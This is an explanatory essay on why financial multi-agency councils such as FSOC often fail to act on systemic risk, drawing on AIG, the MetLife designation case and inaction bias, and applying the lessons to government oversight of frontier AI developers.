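# Why multi-agency bodies fail to act on systemic risk, and what this means for overseeing frontier AI developers

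## What is a multi-agency council, and what is it meant to prevent?

A multi-agency council is a standing body in which the heads or delegates of several government agencies share responsibility for a risk that none of them covers alone. Each agency keeps its own legal powers, budget and priorities. Many of these councils deal with financial stability, and most of those were created after the 2008 crisis. Edge and Liang (2019), in *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks*, examined 58 countries and found financial councils in 11 of them in 2008 and in 47 by 2018. None of the 58 created a new single regulator for financial stability over that decade. The financial councils therefore offer a long record on whether agencies will act on a risk they share, a question governments now face over artificial intelligence.

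### Systemic risk and the case of AIG

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm, or a weakness shared by many, spreads and damages a whole sector or society. Financial officials define it more narrowly. *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016), a joint report by three international bodies, the IMF, FSB and BIS, defines it as the risk of a widespread disruption to financial services that seriously harms the wider economy. The report distinguishes vulnerabilities that build up over time, as when debt rises for years, from those that come from the links between firms at any one moment. American International Group (AIG) had both kinds of vulnerability.

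Before 2008 AIG was the world's largest insurer, with more than $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers. Its unit AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a particular security defaults. Many covered securities built from subprime mortgages. As those mortgages went bad in the summer of 2008, the buyers demanded tens of billions of dollars in cash collateral. The payments threatened AIG's credit rating, and a lower rating entitled the buyers to demand even more. On September 16, one day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Government help eventually reached $182 billion, according to the *June Oversight Report* (2010) of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to review the bailouts.

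*American International Group*, Bernanke's (2009) testimony to Congress as chairman of the Federal Reserve, listed who stood to lose if AIG collapsed. Banks had more than $50 billion at stake, and state and local governments had lent AIG more than $10 billion. Money market funds and other investors held about $20 billion of its short-term debt. He thought the danger went beyond these direct losses. Lehman's default had already forced one prominent money market fund to suspend withdrawals, and investors then rushed to pull their money out of similar funds that had done nothing wrong.

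AIG had many regulators. Fourteen states and Puerto Rico each had primary authority over the insurance subsidiaries based there. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw several investment businesses, but not the parent company or Financial Products. In January 2007, the French banking regulator accepted American supervision of AIG as equivalent to Europe's. After that, European regulators did little to supervise Financial Products, which was based in London. That left the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, which supervised the parent company because AIG owned a savings bank that held 0.14 percent of the group's assets.

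The usual lesson is that no regulator saw more than its own piece. In *5 Priorities for the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank that wants a stronger council, applies this lesson to all of American finance. It says that before the crisis no regulator was responsible for monitoring the whole system. Bernanke likewise told Congress that AIG's mortgage exposure grew "largely out of the sight of its functional regulators", meaning the regulators of its separate businesses.

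Fragmented oversight hid only part of the build-up of risk at AIG. The thrift office, which took a narrow view of its job, missed much of the rest even though it had legal authority over the entire company, including Financial Products. In November 2007, at a meeting of AIG's supervisors, Texas officials told the office about a second problem. AIG was lending out its life insurers' securities and investing the cash it received in mortgage securities, which by then had an unrealized loss of $1 billion. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that the thrift office did not follow up. Its former director, John Reich, later admitted to investigators that he had "no clue" how large AIG's swap liabilities were, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* chapter on the bailout. A council is an obvious remedy for fragmentation, but a much less obvious one for a member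 agency that fails to examine risks within its own authority.

### Supervising firms and supervising the system

Microprudential supervisors check whether each bank or insurer could survive its own losses, while macroprudential officials look at what the firms are doing together. The BIS's *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* (2018) describes how the two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. In a boom, each bank looks solid on its own, so its supervisor sees no need to tighten the rules, while the macroprudential official worries about how much risk the banks are taking in total. In a slump, the supervisor wants every bank to preserve its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, while the macroprudential official wants banks to draw on that capital and keep lending.

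The countercyclical capital buffer is designed for this problem. During a credit boom the authorities raise the amount of capital that banks must hold, and in a downturn they lower it so that banks can take losses without cutting off borrowers. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, ties its guidance to the "credit gap", the distance between current lending and its long-run trend. The guidance sets a lower threshold at a gap of 2 percentage points and an upper one at 10. Officials still have to decide to raise the requirement while business is good and few people see a need.

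### What makes a body a council

Unlike a council, a single regulator makes and enforces rules on its own authority. Eleven of the countries that Edge and Liang studied have no council and rely on one existing agency for system-wide policy. In nine of them, that agency is the central bank.

A council differs from an advisory panel, whose members are outside experts who represent no agency and have no responsibility for the outcome. It also differs from a lead agency, which coordinates the others while each keeps its separate duties. Texas had the lead role for AIG's life insurers, but the title gave it no special legal authority. Three other states led for other lines of insurance, and the regulators never reviewed all of AIG's insurers together.

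An informal working group is a forum where officials exchange information but have no standing duty to deal with the risk. Before 2010, the United States had something close to this in the President's Working Group, which *Rethinking the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Saguato, 2022) describes as a first initiative to coordinate the financial regulators. The distinction between working groups and councils is not sharp. Twelve of the 47 councils in Edge and Liang's data are based on agreements between agencies rather than legislation, and they count as councils because they meet regularly and focus on financial stability.

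Three councils matter most for what follows.

- **The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)** brings together the heads of eight US financial regulators and an independent insurance expert under the chairmanship of the Treasury Secretary. Congress created it in 2010, along with the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a Treasury office that collects data and does research for it.
- **The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)** issues warnings and recommendations on financial risk across the European Union. In November 2016, for example, it warned the finance ministries of eight member states about their housing markets.
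- **The Financial Policy Committee (FPC)** is the Bank of England committee responsible for financial stability, with the Bank's governor in the chair and outside experts among its voting members. It sets the countercyclical buffer itself, and it must respond formally to the remit that the Treasury sends it each year, according to the Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*.

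### Two ladders of powers

Councils differ most in what they can do once they have spotted a danger. Their powers are listed below from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the council can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Call the agencies together to compare information | FSOC must meet at least quarterly |
| Publish warnings | Name a danger without proposing a remedy | The ESRB's 2016 housing warnings |
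| Recommend | Propose a measure that an agency may ignore | Suggestions to member agencies in FSOC's annual report |
| Recommend with act-or-explain | Propose a measure that an agency must follow or give reasons for refusing | Iceland's council proposed buffer increases in 2016 and 2018, and the regulator adopted them |
| Designate | Place a named firm under stricter rules | FSOC can put a non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision |
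| Direct | Set a requirement, or order an agency or firm to act | France's council sets the countercyclical buffer |

Only the last two are compulsory powers, meaning legal powers to make a firm or agency do something or face a penalty. An act-or-explain recommendation makes refusal harder, because the recipient must give reasons, but still allows it. This is why Edge and Liang can cite an FSOC recommendation on money market funds as an example of "comply or explain" while the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) describes FSOC's recommendations as nonbinding.

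Edge and Liang count 47 councils, of which 34 have no power stronger than making a plain recommendation. Ten more can require an agency to act or explain why it hasn't, and only the French, Malaysian and British councils can direct an agency to act. A council with a stronger power doesn't necessarily hold the weaker ones, and the power to designate a firm doesn't include the power to direct it. FSOC can designate a firm by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, but the Federal Reserve then writes and enforces the rules for that firm.

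Information powers, the legal powers to demand documents, data, answers or access to systems, need to be ranked separately from a council's other powers, because a council can be strong in one and weak in the other. At the lowest level, a council receives only what firms and agencies choose to share. The Congressional Oversight Panel, for example, had no subpoena power, and some of AIG's trading partners did not hand over everything it requested. At the next level, a council has a right to data that its member agencies already hold.

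The next level of power lets an agency demand particular facts from a firm, often under certain conditions. The thrift office, for example, could examine an AIG subsidiary that had another regulator only after consulting that regulator and showing that it needed the information. The office's staff knew of no occasion when it had tried. A stronger power requires firms to report regularly without a new request each time. The strongest is the subpoena, a court-enforceable order to produce documents or testimony. FSOC cannot direct a single bank, but it comes close to this highest level through the OFR, which can use subpoenas to collect data. For an AI company, the equivalent of a full set of accounts might be access to the model itself, so that officials can test it.

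### Why frontier AI raises the same problem

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Their generality makes these models difficult to oversee, because the same model may find security flaws in software, answer questions about dangerous pathogens, give a consumer bad financial advice and do routine work inside hundreds of banks. A government may also want to keep it from a rival state. Cybersecurity, biological weapons, consumer protection, financial stability and export control each have their own agency, and each agency assesses the model under its own statute. But the developer makes one decision about how to train the model and when to release it, and that decision affects all of these agencies.

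Both routes to systemic risk exist in frontier AI. A serious failure at one developer could do harm far beyond it, and a flaw in a widely used model would appear in thousands of businesses on the same day. The US government has already responded in a familiar way, by forming a task force of agency heads. The White House created this body, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026 to coordinate AI policy.

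The comparison with finance has a weak point. Financial officials can study many past crises and use imperfect indicators such as the credit gap, while officials who oversee AI have a short history to learn from and no agreed indicator of danger. This makes early action on AI harder to justify and information powers more valuable.

### When inaction counts as failure

Critics give three reasons why financial councils often watch and report without intervening. First, officials have an inaction bias, meaning they tend to leave a tool unused even when using it would do more good than harm. Second, most councils have few compulsory powers, so even a council that wants to act can do little more than persuade. Third, councils don't use their powers to collect information, so they never learn enough to justify a decision.

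A council that does not act, however, may have had no need to. No firm has carried an FSOC designation as a systemically important non-bank since 2018, and the Congressional Research Service offers three possible explanations: no such firm is dangerous any longer, the members do not believe that designation reduces risk, or designation has become politically untenable. The BIS adds reasonable grounds for waiting. Warning indicators raise false alarms, a dangerous boom can look like healthy innovation, and tighter rules may set off a crisis if the system is already fragile. Saguato cites testimony by the law professor Jonathan Macey, who distinguished two mistakes: failing to designate a dangerous firm and designating a harmless one. A council that never designates a firm avoids the second mistake, but how often it makes the first is unknown.

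A fair test has to rest on what officials knew or could have learned at the time. Inaction counts as a failure when four conditions hold:

1. Officials had evidence of a serious risk, or could have obtained it with a power they held.
2. They had a tool that would plausibly have reduced the risk at a cost worth paying.
3. No other body was already dealing with it.
4. They left the tool unused and gave no reason that survives scrutiny.

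The second half of the first condition matters because without it a council could excuse itself by never asking questions. If the second condition fails because the legislature withheld the power, the fault lies with the council's design rather than with its members.

The thrift office's handling of AIG meets all four. AIG disclosed the total value of its swaps in its annual reports. The office had authority over Financial Products, and no other agency supervised that unit. After a limited review in the summer before the crisis, its examiners judged the risk in the swaps too small to measure and postponed a closer look, citing a lack of time and staff. Even so, the Congressional Oversight Panel thought it unlikely that the thrift office, or a more coherent set of regulators, could have prevented the build-up. This test covers only how officials used their powers, so a finding of failure does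 not imply that a better decision would have averted the crisis.

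## What has the US Financial Stability Oversight Council done with its powers?

FSOC's strongest power is designation, which places a non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision. It has designated four companies, most recently in December 2014, and all four designations had ended by October 2018. Since then FSOC has rewritten the conditions for designation twice, and in 2026 it proposed to rewrite them again. It has published warnings more often than it has designated firms. It also keeps a list of eight organizations that process payments and trades, and that list has not changed since 2012.

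### The members and their chair

FSOC has 15 members. The ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary, the heads of the eight regulators, and an insurance expert whom the president appoints. The five nonvoting members are the directors of the Office of Financial Research and Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, and three state officials, one each for insurance, banking and securities.

Each agency head votes alone, even where a bipartisan commission runs the agency. The SEC's chair can therefore support a measure at FSOC that most of the SEC's commissioners would reject. The other commissioners have no right to attend FSOC's meetings, and in 2014 some reportedly complained about this.

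The Treasury Secretary chairs FSOC and in practice sets its agenda, so its priorities change with administrations. Steven Mnuchin, Secretary in the first Trump administration, reportedly told Congress in 2019 that climate change was outside FSOC's remit. His successor, Janet Yellen, made climate change a major focus, and FSOC set up two committees on it. Under Yellen's successor, Scott Bessent, FSOC disbanded both in September 2025. Other topics, such as cybersecurity, have stayed on the agenda throughout.

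FSOC's own office is small. In fiscal year 2024 it had the equivalent of 36 full-time employees and a budget of $11 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. At their September meeting, the members approved $9.3 million for fiscal year 2027, according to Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). Member agencies can also lend staff to FSOC while keeping them on their own payrolls.

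### How FSOC designates a firm

FSOC can designate only a company that is mainly financial, meaning that financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenue or its assets. It can do so if "material financial distress" at the firm could threaten the country's financial stability, or if the firm's size, connections or mix of activities could threaten it on their own. The statute lists ten factors that FSOC must consider, including the firm's debt, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it. FSOC must also consider any other "risk-related" factors it deems appropriate, a phrase that later mattered in court.

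FSOC's 2012 rule and guidance turned this into a sequence of steps. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) described how FSOC applied those steps to the insurer MetLife.

1. Staff screened a broad group of companies against a few numerical measures, such as size and debt.
2. They took a closer look at the firms that stood out, mostly using data that regulators already held, and consulted those regulators. MetLife did not know at this point that FSOC was considering it.
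3. FSOC notified the firms that remained and invited them to submit information.
4. The members voted on whether to propose a designation.
5. The firm could contest the proposal at a hearing, which FSOC may skip in an emergency.
6. The members took a final vote. Designation required two-thirds of them, including the Treasury Secretary.
7. The firm had 30 days to sue. A judge could cancel the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that normally favors the agency.
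8. FSOC had to reconsider each designation at least once a year, and could release a firm by another two-thirds vote that included the Secretary.

Later guidance changed how FSOC chooses and studies firms, but the hearing, the final vote, the right to sue and the yearly review come from the statute.

In July 2013 FSOC told MetLife that its review of the company had reached the in-depth stage. Over the next 14 months MetLife's representatives met FSOC's staff 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC's members proposed a designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November and voted 9–1 in favor on December 18. The in-depth stage alone took 17 months, which may be fast enough for a risk that builds up over years but is too slow for one that develops within weeks.

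### What happened to the four firms

| Firm | Business | Designation | Release | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote |
| Prudential Financial | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court order |

GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, is the best evidence that designation can reduce risk. Before FSOC lifted its designation, the company sold $272 billion of assets, cut its short-term funding by 86 percent and reorganized its corporate structure. Short-term funding is dangerous because lenders can refuse to renew it within days, so this cut made a sudden collapse much less likely. FSOC's figures don't show how much of this General Electric would have done anyway. But the yearly review gave the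 company a clear reason to shrink, and in 2019 Mnuchin argued that designation had encouraged all designated companies to reduce their risks.

The other two releases by vote are harder to assess. Prudential's total assets grew while it was under designation. FSOC published a 66-page explanation of why the company no longer posed a threat, but redacted much of the evidence. The Congressional Research Service found that much of the unredacted evidence contradicted the claim that Prudential had become less important to the financial system.

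Designation was supposed to bring stricter rules on matters such as capital, liquidity and planning for failure. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Federal Reserve proposed such rules for designated non-banks but never finalized them, so they never applied to any of the four. GE Capital is a partial exception, because a July 2015 Federal Register notice, cited by Collyer, set standards for it less than a year before its designation was lifted. The Federal Reserve, a bank regulator, had trouble adapting bank rules to insurers, although the statute allowed it to tailor them, and it supervised the three insurers for years without a finished set of requirements. As a result, nobody knows whether the stricter rules would have made a large insurer safer.

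### Why a court overturned the MetLife designation

MetLife was the only one of the four firms to sue, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted at the time. It first argued that it was not eligible for designation because so much of its business was abroad. Collyer rejected that argument but canceled the designation, finding that FSOC had departed from its own guidance in two ways without admitting it and had wrongly refused to consider costs.

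The guidance sorted FSOC's analysis into six categories. Size, connections to other firms and the difficulty of replacing the firm's services would indicate how much damage the firm's distress could do. Debt, liquidity and existing regulation would indicate how vulnerable the firm was to distress. When FSOC designated MetLife, it used all six categories to assess the potential damage and did not assess how vulnerable the company was. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. FSOC's lawyers insisted that the policy had not changed and so gave Collyer no justification to review.

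FSOC also departed from its guidance in how it assessed the size of the threat. Under the guidance, a firm was a threat only if its distress could disrupt finance severely enough to do "significant damage" to the wider economy. FSOC added up other institutions' exposure to MetLife but did not estimate how much they would lose. For example, it said that investors holding $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security "could sustain losses". It also declined to subtract $48.7 billion of exposure that was covered by collateral. FSOC argued that creditors who seized and sold the collateral would push down prices and hurt other holders of the same assets, so the collateral would shift the risk to others instead of removing it. That is plausible, but FSOC did not estimate how far prices would fall or how much other holders would lose.

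Collyer's ruling on cost relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court had decided the previous year. The Environmental Protection Agency had regulated power plants without considering the cost, which it estimated at $9.6 billion a year. The Court held that the agency could not ignore cost under a statute directing it to regulate where "appropriate". The law on designation also uses the word "appropriate", but only for "risk-related" factors, and FSOC argued that a company's compliance costs are not a risk to the financial system. Collyer answered that heavy costs might weaken MetLife and so make distress more likely, a point to which FSOC had never responded.

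This is the most contestable part of the ruling. When the government appealed, the Constitutional Accountability Center (2017), a legal advocacy group, filed a brief arguing that FSOC had correctly left MetLife's costs out of its decision. The brief also argued that Collyer had replaced FSOC's judgment with her own, although Congress had told courts to defer. FSOC itself had objected that the cost of the rules for MetLife was unknown because the Federal Reserve had not yet written them. Collyer thought this objection came too late, since FSOC had originally called cost irrelevant rather than unknown.

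The judge did not rule on whether MetLife was dangerous. A 2016 Washington Times column made this point against Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew, who had publicly attacked the decision as a reversal of FSOC's findings about the company. But the ruling set a higher standard for later cases. The law firm Dechert concluded that, if it stood, FSOC would need rigorous empirical analysis of how and why distress at a company would harm financial stability. Such analysis is hard to produce for a crisis that has not happened. FSOC had warned that MetLife's reading of the law would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold.

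The Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018, so no higher court decided whether Collyer was right. FSOC could have fixed its departures from the guidance by following it or openly changing it. The cost requirement is a more lasting obstacle, because a firm can invoke it whatever the guidance says.

### The guidance since 2012

FSOC publishes guidance on how it will use its discretion. The guidance can't change the statute, but the MetLife case showed that a firm can hold FSOC to it. Three versions have taken effect, and a fourth is pending.

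| Before a designation | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must FSOC try other remedies first? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it weigh costs against benefits? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it assess how likely the firm is to get into distress? | Yes, on Collyer's reading | Yes | No | Yes |
| How serious must the threat be? | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | Could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |

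The 2019 guidance made designation a last resort. FSOC would start with an "activities-based approach", asking existing regulators to address a risky practice at every firm they oversee instead of singling out one company. It would designate a firm only if that approach did not adequately address the risk, which it expected to happen rarely. FSOC would also give a designated firm an "off-ramp", an explanation of what it could change to have the designation removed.

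FSOC gave sensible reasons for this approach. A rule for a whole market treats competitors equally, and the existing regulators usually know more about the firms and products. However, FSOC can only recommend rules on activities, while it can impose designation. The Congressional Research Service found that regulators have adopted almost no activities-based rules against systemic risk since 2019.

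In 2023, under Yellen, FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* dropped the commitments to try other remedies first, weigh costs and benefits, and assess the likelihood of distress. FSOC called these commitments "unwarranted hurdles". The guidance took effect on January 16, 2024, a year before the administration changed. That was too short a time to test whether easier conditions would lead to more designations, since MetLife's in-depth review alone took 17 months. The guidance also left FSOC open to the cost argument that MetLife had won.

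FSOC announced another review of its guidance on designating nonbank financial firms in September 2025, and staff presented possible revisions that December, as regreport.info reported in *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms* (2025). On March 25, 2026, the members voted unanimously to propose guidance that largely restores the 2019 version. The law firm Debevoise, in *Back to the Future* (2026), concluded that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation.

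The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would also introduce a new step after the preliminary evaluation, in which FSOC identifies actions that the firm or its regulators could take to remove the threat. They would have time to take them before FSOC went further, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026). FSOC would start counting obstacles to economic growth, including regulation that it considers too burdensome, as potential risks to financial stability. Congress created FSOC to spot dangerous gaps in regulation, but this change would also give it a formal reason to look for rules to loosen.

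Another new procedure would have FSOC, in some cases, notify a regulator of a risk in writing and ask for a written reply by a set date, with the regulator's planned actions, their expected effects and a timetable. This could make FSOC more effective because the regulator would find it harder to ignore the problem, though it could still decline to act.

The investment fund industry supports the proposal. In *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), its trade association, the Investment Company Institute, called the proposal a step toward a more transparent and tailored framework. Fund managers have a stake in the conditions for designation because FSOC once considered designating some of them. It dropped the idea early, reportedly under pressure from the industry and the SEC.

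The proposal was not final as of early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance remained in force. Public comments closed on May 14. The US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July 15 meeting reported that staff had briefed members on the comments and that work on a final version would continue. Treasury's account of the September meeting does not mention the proposal.

The changes in guidance may have mattered less than they seem to, since FSOC appears to have had no candidates under either the 2019 or the 2023 version. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of inspectors general from the member agencies (CIGFO), covered December 2019 to July 2024. The committee that handles designations did not meet in that time, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. FSOC said this was because nobody had identified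 a company to designate.

The auditors noted that two other committees met regularly and were watching for threats, and that member agencies thought FSOC could do its job without the designations committee. The auditors suggested changing the charter so that the designations committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review. That is reasonable if the other committees are actively looking for companies that might need designation. But the auditors did not judge whether the 2023 process was adequate, because FSOC was about to replace it.

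### Powers that FSOC has never used

Congress gave FSOC several other powers that it has never used.

- If two member agencies disagree over which of them should regulate a firm or product, they can ask FSOC for a recommendation. None has ever asked.
- By a two-thirds vote, FSOC can suspend or cancel a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that endangers financial stability. The members have never held such a vote.
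- If FSOC finds that a bank with more than $250 billion in assets poses a "grave threat", the Federal Reserve can limit its mergers, products and activities. If that fails, it can make the bank sell assets.
- If FSOC finds a grave threat at a large bank or a designated firm, the Federal Reserve can also cap the firm's debt at 15 times its equity.

An unused emergency power is weak evidence of failure because it is meant for rare events, and a bureau rule that threatens the whole financial system would also be unusual. The lack of disputes brought to FSOC is more puzzling in a country with so many financial regulators. Agencies may be settling their differences in private, as FSOC's founders hoped. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the president chooses the agency heads and is likely to pick people who agree with one another.

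Some of the cooperation FSOC was meant to organize now happens outside it. Since 2020, smaller groups of its members have worked together on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value), problems in the market for government debt, and money market funds, which were the subject of FSOC's only formal recommendation to a regulator, in 2012. These officials were willing to cooperate but apparently found a 15-member body too cumbersome.

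### The interest-rate warning of 2022

FSOC's main product is its annual report, which runs to hundreds of pages. The 2022 report included a box on page 38 warning about interest-rate risk at banks, insurers and pension funds. When interest rates rise, bonds that pay the older, lower rates lose value, and a bank that has to sell them to repay depositors takes the loss. In spring 2023, three of the four largest bank failures in US history occurred, largely because of interest-rate risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators had taken no public action on the warning before the failures.

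FSOC had therefore identified the right danger months in advance. Designation would not have helped, because it covers only non-banks. But the federal bank regulators, who sit on FSOC, already had authority over banks, and FSOC could have made a formal recommendation to them.

Two facts weaken the case against these officials. Much of bank supervision is confidential, so the lack of public action does not prove that supervisors did nothing. Officials could also give a general warning about three industries without knowing which banks were close to failure.

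Still, the warning's purpose is unclear. The annual reports cover many of the same topics, and most of their recommendations are for agencies to keep monitoring an issue or continue existing policy. The 2022 report listed interest-rate risk among dozens of other concerns, with little to suggest that it was the urgent one. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that the reports mainly protect officials from blame if something goes wrong.

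Every year, the law requires each voting member either to state that the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability or to describe what else they should do. This makes each agency head answerable for the whole system, but it's easy to sign such a statement when the council's annual report recommends little more than further monitoring.

### The designations that lasted

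FSOC can also designate financial market utilities, the systems through which firms make payments and settle trades. In 2012 it designated eight, all of which remain designated. They include the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities and settles trades, and the Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between buyers and sellers of options to protect each side if the other defaults. The failure of such a utility could stop thousands of firms from paying one another.

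These designations caused little controversy, mainly because they changed less. A designated insurer gained a new federal supervisor with a background in banking, whereas a designated utility kept its existing regulator (the Federal Reserve, the SEC or the derivatives regulator) and had to meet higher standards for managing risk. In return, the utilities gained benefits, including access to Federal Reserve loans and accounts.

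The list of utilities has been stable partly because of how the law is written. FSOC must reconsider each designated non-bank every year but has no such duty for utilities, and a utility that loses its appeal to FSOC cannot take the case to court. A long-lived designation also does not prove that the higher standards have prevented a failure. Still, FSOC's members have agreed on this list of critical companies and kept it in place under administrations of both parties.

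### Why no firm has been designated since 2014

FSOC's record helps in weighing the Congressional Research Service's three explanations for the lack of designated non-banks since 2018.

One possible explanation is that no remaining firm is dangerous enough to designate. GE Capital's restructuring fits this explanation, but little other evidence does. The largest non-bank financial firms have generally grown since 2018. FSOC also never designated a securities firm, although investment banks such as Lehman Brothers were central to the 2008 crisis. FSOC may have had good reasons in each case, but outsiders cannot check because its deliberations are confidential.

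Another possible explanation is that FSOC's members don't believe that designation reduces risk. This explanation fits the councils that wrote the 2019 guidance and the 2026 proposal, both of which treat designation as a last resort. It is less convincing for the council under Yellen, which made designation easier. That council had little time to use its new guidance, but it had waited until almost the end of its third year to adopt it.

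The remaining explanation is that designation became politically untenable, and the Congressional Research Service gives several reasons to think so. Only four firms were designated, so each could complain of burdens its competitors did not face. Three of the four were insurers, whose industry objected that Congress had left insurance regulation to the states. The process was slow and secretive, and the Federal Reserve never explained clearly what its stricter rules would achieve. In the 2017–2018 Congress, the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish the designation power, but it did not become law.

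The political explanation fits the whole period best because it accounts for the council's record under both parties. But the government also contributed to FSOC's defeat by creating some of the weaknesses that opponents exploited, including the unfinished rules, the blacked-out evidence and the refusal to consider MetLife's costs.

None of this proves that FSOC has overlooked a dangerous firm, because no public evidence identifies one that it should have designated but did not. Its handling of interest-rate risk comes closer to a failure, because FSOC had warned of the danger in print and its members had authority over the banks.

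## Why do council members hesitate to act?

The bank regulators on FSOC took no public action on its 2022 warning about interest-rate risk. Ignorance and a lack of legal power don't fully explain this. Many officials and scholars who study financial councils look instead at the members' incentives, which they think favor leaving things alone, and call the result inaction bias.

### What inaction bias means

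The usual official explanation comes from the ESRB's (2014) handbook for national authorities on using their new powers over banks. The costs of a measure, such as lost business and compliance expenses, appear quickly, while the benefits, such as steadier growth and smaller bills for taxpayers, come years later and are hard to measure. Officials under public pressure over the costs may therefore avoid tightening the rules, or loosen them too soon.

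*Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision* (Schammo, 2019) defines inaction more narrowly, as a conscious decision not to act by someone who was free to act. The decision may be temporary and need not be formally recorded. An official who overlooks a danger has not made such a decision. The thrift office's handling of AIG included both kinds of failure. Its examiners chose to postpone a closer look at the swaps, which is inaction in Schammo's sense, while its director did not know how large the liabilities were.

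A decision not to act reflects bias only if acting would have been better and the officials' incentives steered them away from it. A council may also do nothing because its members are rightly cautious, because an industry has won them over, or because they lack the power to act. The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy.

| Reason for doing nothing | The members' position | What would help |
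|---|---|---|
| Inaction bias | The measure is worth its cost, but backing it is risky for them or their agency | Better incentives |
| Justified caution | Waiting is the best choice on the available evidence | Better evidence |
| Capture by industry | They put the industry's interests first or have adopted its view of the risk | More distance from the industry |
| Lack of power | They want to act but have no suitable tool | New legal powers |

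Inaction bias and capture are hard to separate in practice. Early theories of capture assumed that officials favored an industry for material gain. Schammo also describes subtler forms, in which officials adopt the industry's worldview without noticing. A captured official may believe that a measure is unnecessary, whereas a biased one may suspect that it is needed and still put it off. But lobbying also makes action more unpleasant for officials who are not captured, so both problems can affect the same decision.

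### Immediate costs and invisible benefits

People feel the costs of limits on mortgage lending sooner and more clearly than the benefits. *Debiasing Macroprudential Policy* (Keller, 2019) discusses caps on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home. Such a cap can shut out first-time buyers, who are often young or have little money. These buyers feel the effect at once, and politicians want their votes. The people whom the cap protects from a housing crash years later will probably never know that it helped them. The BIS observes that policymakers rarely get credit for preventing a crisis.

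The best time to tighten the rules is during a boom, which is also when doing so is least popular. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve who later joined the FPC, gave an example from before 2008 in *Institutions for macroprudential regulation* (Kohn, 2014). When US bank regulators drew attention to heavy lending on commercial property by small and regional banks, Congress and the industry resisted fiercely.

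Council members also hesitate because memories of past crises fade. Keller applies the idea of "disaster myopia", the tendency to underestimate rare events with very large effects. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and once a probability seems low enough, they treat it as zero. Keller cites research that puts the average financial cycle at 16 to 20 years, long enough for an official to reach a senior post without having handled a crisis. Some of the harms that people fear from advanced AI have no precedent, so officials have no example to recall.

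In *Overcoming macroprudential inertia* (2019), Martin Taylor, an outside member of the FPC since 2013, said he suspected that all central bank policymakers suffer from inertia. People who make important decisions are afraid of getting them wrong, he said, and the temptation to wait for another month or quarter of data "can be overwhelming". He considered this a structural problem rather than "professional cowardice". In his account, members act once they are more afraid of wrongly doing nothing than of wrongly acting. He thought members with a business background generally wanted to act sooner because they had suffered in business for being late, though he added that they were not always right.

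Taylor thought the countercyclical capital buffer was especially vulnerable to inertia. Officials can't always tell where the economy is in the credit cycle, and they tend to raise the buffer gradually. Banks then have 12 months to comply with each increase. But releasing the buffer in a crisis helps only if it is already large. The UK buffer was 1 percent when Taylor spoke, and he doubted that releasing it would make much difference to lending. If a committee keeps waiting for clearer evidence, its main crisis tool may therefore be too small to help when a crisis comes.

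His account also suggests that officials do not always hesitate to act. The FPC limited the share of mortgages that banks could grant at high multiples of the borrower's income, and met "astonishingly little pushback". Taylor attributed this to unusually high public support for intervention after the financial crisis, which he did not expect to last. If he was right, officials find it easiest to act soon after a disaster and hardest when the next one is building.

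### Shared blame

A sensible official can reject a worthwhile measure to avoid blame. Suppose a measure costing 20 would prevent a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is 50, so the measure would save society 30 on average. Suppose also that one of the council's ten members cares only about blame. If the loss occurs, all ten share the blame equally, so this member's expected share is 5. If the council adopts the measure, critics blame this member for its full cost of 20. The member opposes the measure because adopting it brings more expected blame.

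These numbers are only an illustration, and real officials care about more than blame, but the example shows how members become biased against acting when the blame for harm is shared more widely than the blame for preventing it. This member would support the measure if they expected to bear at least 40 percent of the blame for the loss, or if the chance of the loss rose to 20 percent. If all ten members also shared the blame for the measure equally, each would weigh an expected blame of 5 for the loss against 2 for the measure, and would vote to act.

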